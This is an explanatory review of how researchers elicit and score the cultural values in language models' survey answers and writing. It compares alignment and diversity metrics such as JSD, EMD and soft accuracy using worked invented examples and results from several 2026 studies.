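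Reasoning before answering helped three of the four models when Libovický sampled their answers, but it doubled EuroLLM's distance. Under greedy decoding, it doubled Mistral's distance and more than doubled Qwen's. He recommends combining reasoning with at least 100 samples, the number needed for a stable estimate. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed used between one and ten. For Mistral, however, the recommended setting made the links between answers to different questions less like people's. He did not test today's much larger models or models answering as members of a culture, so the advice may not hold for them.

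Sampling only one answer per culture raises the noise floor of a diversity score, by more for some models than for others. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn repeated identical prompts, mostly at temperature 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its most common answer 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 76%. Xu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 for the Qwen and Llama models and at 1.0 for the rest, so some of the differences in diversity between their models could come from temperature. Averaging many samples for each culture before comparing cultures would remove most of the noise.

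A researcher can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to each option as its first token, without sampling an answer. This method, used by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues, gives a whole distribution from a single run. But the most probable first token often doesn't match the answer that the model goes on to write. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite studies that found mismatches in more than half of cases for some models. The method also can't be used in the usual way when the model reasons before answering, because the first token is then part of the reasoning.

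### Values in ordinary writing

A model's survey answers, such as a rating of the importance of family from 1 to 4, may be a poor guide to the values in the advice, stories and essays that people usually ask for. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared forced multiple-choice answers with less constrained formats, including free responses. Alignment was stronger when the format didn't force a choice.

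Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, go further and do without survey questions. Their method, DOVE, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares essays, articles and blog posts by people with texts that a model writes on the same topics. The human texts come from South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. The method has three steps:

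1. A language model builds a list of values, such as "filial devotion", from a large collection of texts. It splits values that are too broad and merges near-duplicates.
2. A language model identifies which of these values each text expresses, which gives one distribution of values for the human texts and another for the model's.
3. The score depends on how much it would cost to turn one distribution into the other, where moving weight between similar values costs less than moving it between unrelated ones.

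Lee and colleagues tested whether the DOVE score responds to real changes by steering a model towards one culture at a time. The score for that culture rose by 5.6% on average, and the scores for contrasting cultures fell by 5.4%. A score based on the World Values Survey changed by only 0.08%, which is surprising because country prompts clearly moved survey answers in the studies above.

They also checked whether each score predicted how well 12 models detected content that people in a culture consider harmful. The correlation was 0.32 for DOVE and 0.16 for the World Values Survey. This favours DOVE, but both estimates are imprecise with only 12 models, and a model can recognise what people consider harmful without sharing their values. DOVE's correlation also depends somewhat on which model identifies the values. It fell to 0.28 when the weaker GPT-5 nano replaced GPT-5.2.

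A simpler approach rates free-text responses on fixed scales. *PLURAL* (2026) uses 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies. One dilemma might be whether a company should pay bonuses by merit or equally. A second language model rates each response from 1 to 7 on the relevant cultural dimension, and the researchers compare the ratings with a country's profile.

Re³Culture suggests that questionnaires have a similar limitation for people. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in a standard values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered to them in concrete situations, across more than 6,000 questions in total. The questionnaire answers matched how participants ordered pairs of values in a situation only about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity outweighed independence in questions about law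 and rights, but independence came well ahead in questions about personal life choices.

The 53% figure probably understates what questionnaires can do. Yao and colleagues used a language model to translate people's situational values into the questionnaire's categories, and any errors in that step would push the result towards 50%. Predicting one person's priorities in one situation is also much harder than describing a country's average values, which is what most alignment scores require.

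Diversity scores based on multiple-choice answers can also miss differences in people's reasons. In data from Yao and colleagues, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. The researchers therefore ask people to rank their values as well as write a response. A language model judged 95.3% of the responses consistent with the writer's ranking, but it also judged 84.5% consistent after the researchers swapped the top two values. The responses evidently reflect the chosen values, but reflect the order of those values less clearly.

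### Signs of a bad elicitation

Refusals are the easiest problem to detect, and they vary with the prompt. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's experiments, the share of usable answers rose from 89.7% when the prompt gave no perspective to 96.6% when it gave a nationality in English. For GPT-4 alone, it rose from 55% to 96%. The questions with the fewest usable answers were about pride in one's nationality and whether abortion is justifiable. An overall rate can hide gaps in particular countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain in the July 2026 study, but with that prompt it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions. Its refusals were concentrated in Arabic, so its results for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco rest on fewer questions than those for other countries.

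Option-order effects are harder to notice because every answer looks valid. Kabir and colleagues found that models answered inconsistently when the options were reordered, and Khan and colleagues' earlier result was that such changes can exceed the differences between countries. Asking each question with the options in both orders reveals the problem, and averaging the two answers reduces it.

A similar test is to reword a question without changing its meaning. Research cited by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that larger models are fairly consistent across paraphrases, but less so on controversial topics.

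Not every change in an answer is an error. *Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that people who know a culture well act differently in different contexts, so a competent model should too. It proposes dividing how much a model's preferences change across meaningfully different contexts by how much they change across incidental rewordings. This ratio would also be useful for country prompts. If reversing the options changes a model's answers as much as replacing "Nigeria" with "Denmark", the model's diversity score mostly measures its sensitivity to wording.

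## Scoring alignment with human answers

Researchers use several formulas to turn survey answers into an alignment score, and the same answers can score well on one and badly on another. An invented survey shows why. Ten people from one country answer three questions, and two models, each playing a person from that country, answer them ten times each. Higher numbers mean more agreement.

| Question | Scale | Ten people | Model A | Model B |
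|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can most people be trusted? | 1–2 | six 1s, four 2s | ten 1s | eight 1s, two 2s |
| Is religion important? | 1–4 | one 1, two 2s, three 3s, four 4s | ten 3s | two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, four 4s |
| Is divorce justifiable? | 1–10 | four 1s, three 5s, three 8s | ten 5s | five 1s, two 5s, three 8s |

Model A repeats one moderate answer to each question. Model B varies its answers much as people do.

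### Scores for single answers

Xu and colleagues compare one model answer per question with the country's majority answer:

alignment = 1 − √Σ(xₖ − μₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²

Here xₖ is the model's answer to question k, μₖ is the majority answer, and Δₖ is the largest possible difference, which is one less than the number of options. The score is 1 if the model matches every majority answer and 0 if it is at the opposite end of the scale every time. For a group of simulated people from different cultures, Xu and colleagues average the members' scores.

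The majority answers in the invented survey are 1, 4 and 1. If each model's most common answer counts as its single answer, Model A is off by 0, 1 and 4 points and scores 1 − √17/√91, or 0.57. Model B scores 1.

Because the formula squares the differences, questions with long scales dominate it. A complete disagreement adds 81 to the sum on a ten-point question, 9 on a four-point question and only 1 on a two-option question. A model that got only the divorce question completely wrong would score 0.06, while one that got only the other two completely wrong would score 0.67. In the World Values Survey, the ten-point questions include those on whether divorce, abortion and other behaviours are justifiable, so these topics strongly influence the result. Rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1 before squaring, as Libovický does, removes the imbalance and would raise Model A's score to 0.68.

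Squaring also means that a few large errors lower the score more than many small errors with the same total. If all questions have equally long scales, a model that is off by a tenth of the scale on every question scores 0.90, while a model that is off by the full scale on a tenth of the questions and right on the rest scores 0.68.

Zhang and colleagues use soft accuracy, which has neither property. For two answers yᵢ and yⱼ to an ordered question with |q| options, it is

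soft accuracy = 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (|q| − 1)

For questions without an order, the score is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ. Every question has equal weight. Zhang and colleagues compare the model's answer under each persona with the answer of the real respondent it describes. The invented people have no backgrounds from which to write personas, so the fair equivalent is to average over every pairing of a person's answer and a model answer. Model A's answer on religion differs from people's answers by 0.8 points on average, so it scores 1 − 0.8/3, or 0.73. Averaged over the three questions, Model A scores 0.69 and Model B 0.60, which reverses their earlier order.

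### Scores for distributions

Other scores compare the share of people who chose each option with the share of model answers. Several start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/Q(i))

P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of answers that choose option i in the two distributions. The KL divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical, but it is infinite if P includes an option that no answer in Q chooses. If P is the human distribution, the divergence would be infinite for Model A on every question. Swapping P and Q also changes the result.

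Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) solves both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so 1 − JSD can be used as an alignment score. On the trust question, people split 60% to 40% and Model A splits 100% to 0%. The average of the two distributions is 80% to 20%, which gives a JSD of 0.24. Averaged over the survey, 1 − JSD is 0.59 for Model A and 0.98 for Model B. Some studies, including one by Durmus and colleagues according to Libovický's review, instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, since a divergence of 0.25 is a distance of 0.5.

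JSD doesn't depend on the order of the options. If Model A had answered 8 on divorce instead of 5, its score would be the same, because three people chose each. The earth mover's distance (EMD), also called the Wasserstein-1 distance, does take order into account. It measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

EMD = Σ |F_P(i) − F_Q(i)|

F_P(i) and F_Q(i) are the shares of answers at option i or below. For Model B's answers on divorce to match the human answers, one of its ten answers has to move from 1 to 5, an average of 0.4 points per answer. Dividing the distance by the length of the scale makes questions comparable. One minus the average distance is then 0.69 for Model A and 0.90 for Model B. *CuMA* (2026), which proposes a method for training models on conflicting cultural values, reports EMD on World Values Survey questions for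 this reason, alongside ordinary accuracy.

### Agreement across topics

Rystrøm and colleagues instead score whether the topics that are popular among people are also popular in a model's answers. They ask a model to imagine a researcher who interviews ten representative citizens about a topic, and to summarise each interview. A second model labels each summary as for or against. The prompts are in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and never name a country, so the language is the only cue to the culture.

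This gives a share in favour for each of 35 topics. The alignment score is the Spearman rank correlation between these shares and the survey's. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a topic's rank among the model's answers and its rank among people's, and n is the number of topics. In the invented survey, counting answers in the upper half of the scale as in favour, people's shares are 40% for trust, 70% for religion and 30% for divorce. Model B's are 20%, 60% and 30%. It has trust and divorce the wrong way round, so its score is 0.5. Model A's shares are 0%, 100% and 0%, which gives 0.87 after allowing for the tie. A model with shares of 80%, 90% and 70% would score a perfect 1, although it exaggerates support for everything.

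The table shows all five scores, together with those of an exact copy of the ten people's answers.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean score (Xu and colleagues) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft accuracy (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 − JSD | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 − EMD, rescaled | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation across topics (Rystrøm and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

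Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models that are better at a language are also better aligned with its speakers. They compared three Gemma models from Google and three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o). For Gemma, higher scores on language benchmarks went with higher alignment in all four languages. For OpenAI, this was true only in English. There was no clear relation in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the models with higher scores were less aligned. With only three models in each family, these trends are fragile, but they are evidence against assuming that improving a model's language ability will also improve its cultural alignment.

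A model's self-consistency, the correlation between its answers when it is asked about the same topics twice, predicted alignment better. With other factors equal, the regression predicts an alignment score 0.62 higher for a perfectly consistent model than for one that answers at random. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because noise in a model's answers lowers their correlation with anything else. If two rounds of answers correlate at 0.25, neither can be expected to correlate with people's answers at much more than 0.5, the square root of 0.25, even if the model's average answers would match people's perfectly.

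### The answers that maximise each score

The exact copy gets a perfect score on every measure except soft accuracy, on which Model A scores higher. Whenever a measure compares a model with single respondents, and the model can't predict which respondent will give which answer, repeating one well-chosen answer scores at least as well as varying the answers.

Exact match, the simplest case, gives one point when the model's answer matches the respondent's and zero otherwise. A model that always gives the same answer scores the share of people who chose it, so it does best by giving the most common answer, the mode. A model that varies its answers scores a weighted average of those shares, which can't exceed the largest of them. On the religion question, always answering 4 scores 0.40, while copying the human distribution scores 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.30.

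For soft accuracy on an ordered question, the best constant answer is the median. Suppose a model raises its answer by one point. It moves one point closer to everybody above its old answer and one point further from everybody else. Raising the answer therefore helps as long as more than half of people are above it. On the religion question, going from 2 to 3 brings the model closer to seven people and further from three. Going from 3 to 4 brings it closer to four and further from six. The best answer is 3, although 4 is the most common. Varying doesn't help here either, because the result is again an average of the scores for constant answers. (With squared differences from single respondents, the best constant would be the mean.)

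A model could score higher by using a persona's details to predict that person's answers, but small models show little sign of doing this. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) gave two models descriptions of real European respondents based on 20 background traits. Within a country, the median correlation between a model's answers and the respondents' own was at most 0.028 in any of the four main set-ups. A regression on only five traits reached 0.21. For models like these, soft accuracy mostly measures how well they choose a typical answer.

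But models don't necessarily find the best constant answer. One question in Zhang and colleagues' study asked how much people trust those of another nationality. Among human respondents, 53.8% said "trust somewhat", making it both the mode and the median. Nearly all of the fine-tuned models said "do not trust very much" every time. "Trust somewhat" covers the range of nearby opinions better, by about five points of soft accuracy out of 100, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' answer covers that range. The training data may partly explain the models' choice, since the researchers selected it for diverse responses, and the share of people giving each answer could differ from that in the test data.

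Distribution scores don't have this weakness. The best constant answer is still the mode for JSD and the median for EMD, but in the invented survey no constant answer scores above 0.66 with JSD or 0.69 with EMD, and only the full human distribution scores 1. (Model A's EMD score equals its soft accuracy because, when a model gives only one answer, every respondent's answer has to be moved to it.) Yao and colleagues define cultural alignment as matching the distribution of judgements within a community, which soft accuracy can't test.

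Distribution scores need more samples. In Libovický's tests, the KL divergence took several hundred to settle, compared with about 100 for the mean squared difference. Distribution scores also don't show whether a model has assigned answers to the right groups. If simulated religious respondents gave the answers of atheists, and simulated atheists gave those of religious people, the national distribution could still match the human one perfectly.

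### How much the scores disagree on real models

Libovický scored the same answers with the mean squared difference and the KL divergence. Across all his set-ups, the two measures had a correlation of 0.465. Their rank correlation was higher, at 0.717, so they agreed more on the order of the results than on the size of the differences between them. The ordinary correlation also varied by model, at 0.832 for Mistral but 0.276 for LLaMA 3.

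The choice of metric can determine whether a change appears to bring a model closer to a population. When LLaMA answered the English questions with only a number, switching from greedy decoding to sampling reduced its mean squared difference from Americans by a quarter but raised its KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. The metric also affects how the gap between a model and a population compares with the gaps between populations. With reasoning and sampling, LLaMA's mean squared difference from Americans was smaller than that between Germans and Iranians, but its KL divergence was 1.47, more than three times the largest value between any two of the countries (0.44).

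Neither metric captures how people's answers to different questions are related, but Libovický's self-correlation distance does. For every pair of questions, he calculates the correlation between the answers, once across human respondents and once across the model's sampled conversations. This gives one table of correlations for people and one for the model. He then subtracts one table from the other and takes the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

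On this measure, Mistral was 1.62 from Americans, further than any two human populations were from each other. The norm of a single table shows how strongly the answers are linked overall. It was 2.80 for Mistral and 1.66 for Americans, so Mistral's answers were much more tightly linked. A model whose answers had no links at all would be at most that same 1.66 from Americans, so Mistral was hardly closer. Mistral was 1.58 from Chinese respondents, further than a model without links would be (at most 1.13). The experiment may have contributed to the tight links in Mistral's answers, because each model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them.

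Libovický describes matching averages and matching these links as sometimes opposing qualities. Across all his results, a smaller mean squared difference tended to go with a larger self-correlation distance (a correlation of −0.389). But the correlation was negative only for Mistral and LLaMA and weakly positive for EuroLLM and Qwen, so the two qualities do not conflict in general.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a similar split with a different method. They compared persona prompts for a small model, phi-3, with OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of particular groups. Each simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, on 193 World Values Survey questions, with 500 samples per question. OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers on individual questions. Persona prompting was slightly better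 at reproducing how answers to different questions vary together across groups, though neither did this well. The second comparison is less certain because each correlation uses only ten groups, some of which overlap.

### What a score has to beat

In the invented survey, choosing options at random gives a soft accuracy of 0.57, and the highest score possible without knowing which respondent is which is 0.69. Nearly all of the useful range lies between those two numbers, so a score of 0.69 is better than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. A real study has different limits, but the range between them will also be much narrower than 0 to 1, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

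One baseline is to predict a person's answers from those of someone in another country. In Zhang and colleagues' data, respondents from different countries differ by 37.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, so this baseline would score about 62. One of their fine-tuned Mistral models scored 69.9, only eight points better. On Rystrøm and colleagues' measure, the models did worse than another country's answers would. Their best scores were around 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95. (The models' scores are rank correlations and the countries' are ordinary correlations, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.) Other baselines are the most common answer in each country, which beat all 16 of Ziaei's models, and a model that ignores culture.

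Wang used a harder baseline to beat, which estimates a country's average answer from its neighbours' averages without a language model. The study took 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries and simulated 685 respondents per country with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares this baseline with Qwen, the better of the two models. The correlation is calculated across countries for each question, and the error is the average distance from the true country average as a share of the scale.

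| Method | Median correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answering as each respondent | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region and GDP per capita | 0.62 | 0.052 |

The neighbours had the smaller error on 41 of the 42 questions. Their advantage in ranking countries is less certain. With a prompt that gave only the country, Qwen reached a correlation of 0.52, and two identical runs typically differed by 0.06.

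The gap in errors is much larger than the gap in correlations because a correlation doesn't depend on level or spread. For example, predictions of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 correlate perfectly with true country averages of 2, 5 and 8. Lin's concordance coefficient corrects for this by multiplying the correlation by a factor that falls below 1 when the level or spread is wrong. For Qwen, the median factor was 0.13.

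Pooling questions can hide a model's poor ranking of countries. When Wang calculated a single correlation across all 1,260 combinations of country and question, Qwen's was 0.82, even though it had ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. Most of that correlation came from differences between the questions, since answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have higher averages than answers on a scale from 1 to 4.

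Those reversals were mostly due to the prompt. Ten of the 11 questions had scales that ran opposite to their wording, such as 1 for strong agreement, and the prompt gave only the range of numbers. Naming the ends of the scale in words removed most of the problem, so Qwen's correlation of 0.44 understates what it could do. Wang tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may estimate levels better. The baseline needs recent surveys from similar countries, which are easy to find in Europe but not everywhere. Where they exist, a model is useful for estimating national averages only if its estimates are more accurate than the baseline's.

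## Scoring diversity across cultures

Researchers usually calculate one diversity score from a model's answers and another from people's answers, then use the people's score to judge how large the model's should be.

Suppose people in three invented countries answer two yes/no questions, and a model answers the same questions many times while playing the role of people from each country. The table gives the share of yes answers.

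| Country | Is religion important? (people) | Is religion important? (model) | Can most people be trusted? (people) | Can most people be trusted? (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Q | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| R | 30% | 60% | 90% | 80% |

The model puts the countries in the right order on both questions, but makes them too similar.

### Five scores for the same answers

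Xu and colleagues use one answer per culture to each question. The distance between two cultures is

distance = √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²

where xₖ and yₖ are their answers to question k and Δₖ is the largest possible difference. This is the same distance as in their alignment score, except that both sets of answers now come from the model, so questions with long scales dominate it too. **Pairwise diversity** is the average distance over all pairs of cultures. For the human figure, they use each country's majority answers.

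In the invented survey, the majority answers are yes and no in P, yes and yes in Q, and no and yes in R. P and Q disagree on one of the two questions, as do Q and R, so each pair has a distance of √1/√2, or 0.71. P and R disagree on both, so their distance is 1, and the average across the three pairs is 0.80. The model's most common answers for Q and R are identical, which lowers its average to 0.47.

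**Structural diversity**, also from Xu and colleagues, averages only the distances in the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the cultures with the smallest total length. For people in the three countries, the tree's two links are P–Q and Q–R, and their average is 0.71. The model's average is 0.35. The difference from pairwise diversity matters most when cultures form distinct groups. If two of four countries answer yes to everything and the other two answer no, pairwise diversity is 0.67, but structural diversity is 0.33 because only one of the tree's three links joins the two groups.

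Zhang and colleagues compare simulated individuals from different countries. Their **soft-accuracy dissimilarity** is one minus the soft accuracy between two personas' answers, averaged over questions and pairs. On a yes/no question, this is the probability that the two disagree. Among people, it is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 for P and R on religion. The average over all pairs and both questions is 0.54 for people and 0.47 for the model.

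A researcher can also calculate the JSD between countries from each country's full distribution of answers. The average over country pairs and questions is 0.15 for people and 0.04 for the model.

The **ratio of standard deviations** divides the spread of country averages in the model's answers by the spread in the survey. A ratio of 1 would mean that the averages vary as much in the model's answers as in the survey. On religion, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for the model and 30 for people, a ratio of 0.33. On trust, the ratio is 0.67.

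| Score | People | Model | Model as a share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise diversity | 0.80 | 0.47 | 59% |
| Structural diversity | 0.71 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Soft-accuracy dissimilarity | 0.54 | 0.47 | 86% |
| JSD between countries | 0.15 | 0.04 | 27% |
| Standard deviation between countries | 30 points | 15 points | 50% |

The same model preserves from 27% to 86% of human diversity, depending on the score. JSD gives the lowest figure because it grows roughly with the square of the gap between two countries, so halving the gap cuts the score to about a quarter. Soft-accuracy dissimilarity gives the high figure for a different reason.

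### Disagreement between people and differences between countries

A score based on pairs of individuals mixes differences between countries with disagreement within them. If two countries both split 50/50 on a yes/no question, a random person from one will disagree with a random person from the other half the time, even though the countries don't differ. In the invented survey, a model that chose every simulated person's answer by coin toss would have a soft-accuracy dissimilarity of 0.50. That is closer to the human figure of 0.54 than the score of the model that gets the order of the countries right.

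The remedy is to calculate the same score for pairs from the same country and subtract it.

| Answers | Different countries | Same country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Model | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Coin tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

For two countries and a yes/no question, the difference is exactly (p − q)², where p and q are the shares who say yes. So it is zero whenever the countries have the same distribution of answers, no matter how much people within each country disagree. The same holds for soft accuracy on longer ordered scales.

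On the real trust question, a Brazilian and a Chinese respondent disagree about 61% of the time. Two respondents from the same country disagree about 29% of the time, averaged over the two countries. Subtracting this within-country disagreement removes almost half of the cross-country figure, even though the countries are 57 percentage points apart.

Zhang and colleagues report no same-country comparison. Their score is 37.9 for people and between 17.5 (Gemma 2) and 31.2 (Qwen 2.5) for the six models before cultural fine-tuning. The models' lower scores could mean that they distinguish too little between countries, that simulated people from the same country agree too much, or both. Using greedy decoding doesn't show which explanation is right, because the personas also differ in age, education, social class and other traits, so two simulated Nigerians can give different answers.

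Language models may simulate too much agreement among people from the same country. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of simulated answers by that of people's answers. This ratio measures diversity within cultures, although the paper's title refers to cross-cultural variance. Across ten off-the-shelf, post-trained models, the standard deviation of simulated answers was between 58% and 87% of the human one.

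Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, found a much larger loss. In their data, 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians each made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The researchers had models make these choices in the role of each person, then placed real and simulated people on a map according to their choices. The variance among simulated people was 0.4% to 10.5% of that among real people. In standard deviations, which are easier to compare with Ziaei's figures, that is roughly 6% to 32%.

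Models don't always err in this direction. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) looked for shared views within ten countries in World Values Survey data and found that models often either failed to produce a consensus or greatly overstated it.

Model answers can also vary too little both between countries and within them. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed model answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map and found that country prompts moved the answers only part of the way to a country's real position, and that simulated people were clustered much more tightly than real ones.

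Regression is another way to isolate the effect of country. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* used 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries and estimated how life satisfaction differed between countries after adjusting for traits such as income, health, education and employment. Among real people, the estimates ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions varied less. Unlike subtracting same-country disagreement, this method removes differences that arise only because one country's respondents are richer or healthier than another's.

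### The levels in 18 models

Xu and colleagues leave out disagreement among people from the same country by asking models for one typical answer per culture. In their main experiment, each of 18 models answered 223 questions as respondents from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, five countries the researchers chose because they differ substantially.

People's majority answers had a pairwise diversity of 44.07 on a scale from 0 to 100. The most diverse model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12. The table lists each family's models from oldest to newest.

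| Family | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25.46 (4o-mini) | 31.43 (5-mini) | 25.06 (5.4) |
| Claude | 28.85 (3.5 Haiku) | 26.57 (Sonnet 4.5) | 28.44 (Opus 4.7) |
| Gemini | 36.12 (2.5 Pro) | 33.21 (3 Flash) | 32.55 (3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Grok | 25.18 (3) | 30.60 (4) | 27.42 (4.3) |
| Qwen | 20.44 (2.5, 32B) | 24.61 (3, 32B) | 29.82 (3.5, 27B) |
| Llama | 34.98 (3.1, 70B) | 33.21 (3.3, 70B) | 23.60 (4 Scout) |

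Newer models were not consistently more diverse. The score rose with each release only for Qwen, and it fell with each release for Gemini and Llama. These comparisons are rough because the Gemini models, for example, also differ in price and size class.

The gap was wider for structural diversity. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.60 and people scored 39.37, so Gemini reached 75% of the human level, compared with 82% for pairwise diversity. People's structural score is 89% of their pairwise score, compared with 82% for Gemini and 78% for GPT-5.4. The models evidently reduce the differences between cultures overall and bring some cultures especially close together.

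The result doesn't depend on those five countries. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on all 11,628 possible groups of five from 19 countries. Most groups scored between 20 and 30, and the highest score ranged from 29.2 to 35.5 across the three models.

They also varied the size of the group from 2 to 19 countries and compared the model's most diverse group of each size with the most diverse real group. The gap was fairly small for small groups and grew with the number of countries. A study of two or three strongly contrasting countries could therefore make a model look better than a study of many would. But the small gap for pairs shows only that a model can place two countries almost as far apart as the most different real pair, which may be two other countries.

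As with the scores in earlier sections, the size of the gap also depends on the use of majority answers as the human reference.

### What the noise floor can correct

Because Xu and colleagues sampled the models' answers, chance accounts for some of the diversity. The pairwise noise floor, which they measured with five respondents who were all Chinese, ranged from 4.57 to 15.21 across nine models, according to the paper's appendix. (The main text gives 6.98 to 15.21, but 6.98 is a structural score.)

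It would be a mistake to subtract the noise floor from the score directly. The distances come from squared differences, and random errors add up in squares. The squared difference between two sampled answers is, on average, the squared difference between the model's average answers for the two cultures, plus the variance of each answer. When both respondents are Chinese, only the variances remain. An approximate correction is therefore

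corrected score ≈ √(score² − floor²)

The table shows the effect on the most and least diverse models if their noise floors were at either end of the range.

| Model | Reported score | Corrected, floor of 4.57 | Corrected, floor of 15.21 | Floor of 15.21 subtracted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 35.8 | 32.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.4 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 5.2 |

Noise matters much more for models with low scores, and correcting for it widens their gap from people. But the formula assumes that a model's answers are equally variable for every culture, and an experiment with only Chinese respondents can't test that. A model might be more consistent when answering as a Chinese person than as a Nigerian. Xu and colleagues treat the floor as a reference rather than an exact correction, because sampling noise and cultural variation may not be fully separable.

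The floor also does not account for prompt wording. All five Chinese respondents get the same prompt, whereas a Brazilian and a Nigerian get different ones, and even trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. Rewording the Chinese prompt for each respondent would be a stricter control.

### The size of differences and their pattern

A model can have the right amount of diversity and still be wrong about which cultures hold which values. If the model in the invented survey swapped its answers for P and R, all five diversity scores would stay the same, even though it would describe the least religious country as the most religious. A model in Wang's study made this kind of error, ranking countries backwards on some questions.

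*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) therefore measured the size and pattern of cultural variation separately. It used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours are in each of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Four models estimated each society's average rating for each of these 150 scenarios five times.

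To compare the size of the differences between societies, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. To compare the pattern of those differences, they correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. They calculated both measures for each scenario and then averaged the results. The corrected columns account for random error in the survey and, for the correlation, in the models' answers too.

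| Model | Size ratio | Size ratio, corrected | Correlation | Correlation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The models' ratings differed between societies about half as much as people's did, and they only weakly reflected which societies were more permissive about a given behaviour. A general reluctance to use the ends of the scale doesn't explain either problem, because within a single society the models' ratings of the 150 scenarios varied more than people's did. Those ratings also correlated with people's at 0.83 or higher, so the models captured how acceptability differs between behaviours better than how it differs between societies.

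How closely the models matched the pattern also varied by behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that people tend to object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that texts may discuss cultural differences over such behaviours more explicitly, but caution that 15 behaviours are too few to be sure.

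The human averages come from convenience samples in which an average of 70% of respondents were students, so they may misstate some differences between societies. Two checks make this less likely to be the main explanation. On three measures of values, the samples' averages correlated with those from representative surveys at 0.73 to 0.85. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with students' answers, the correlation was still only 0.30.

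Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found a similar problem with moral judgements. Their model's answers varied considerably with the language of the prompt, but did not reproduce the differences between countries in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

### When more diversity is worse

Eriksson and colleagues also prompted the models in local languages, and Claude's results show that a diversity score can rise without much gain in accuracy. Across 16 societies, Claude's size ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation with people rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Part of such an increase could be noise, so the researchers ran another test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, counting only variation that recurred when they repeated the question. Claude's size ratio still rose from 0.41 to 0.80, but its answers matched the real differences between the four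 countries no more closely than before.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a further test because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

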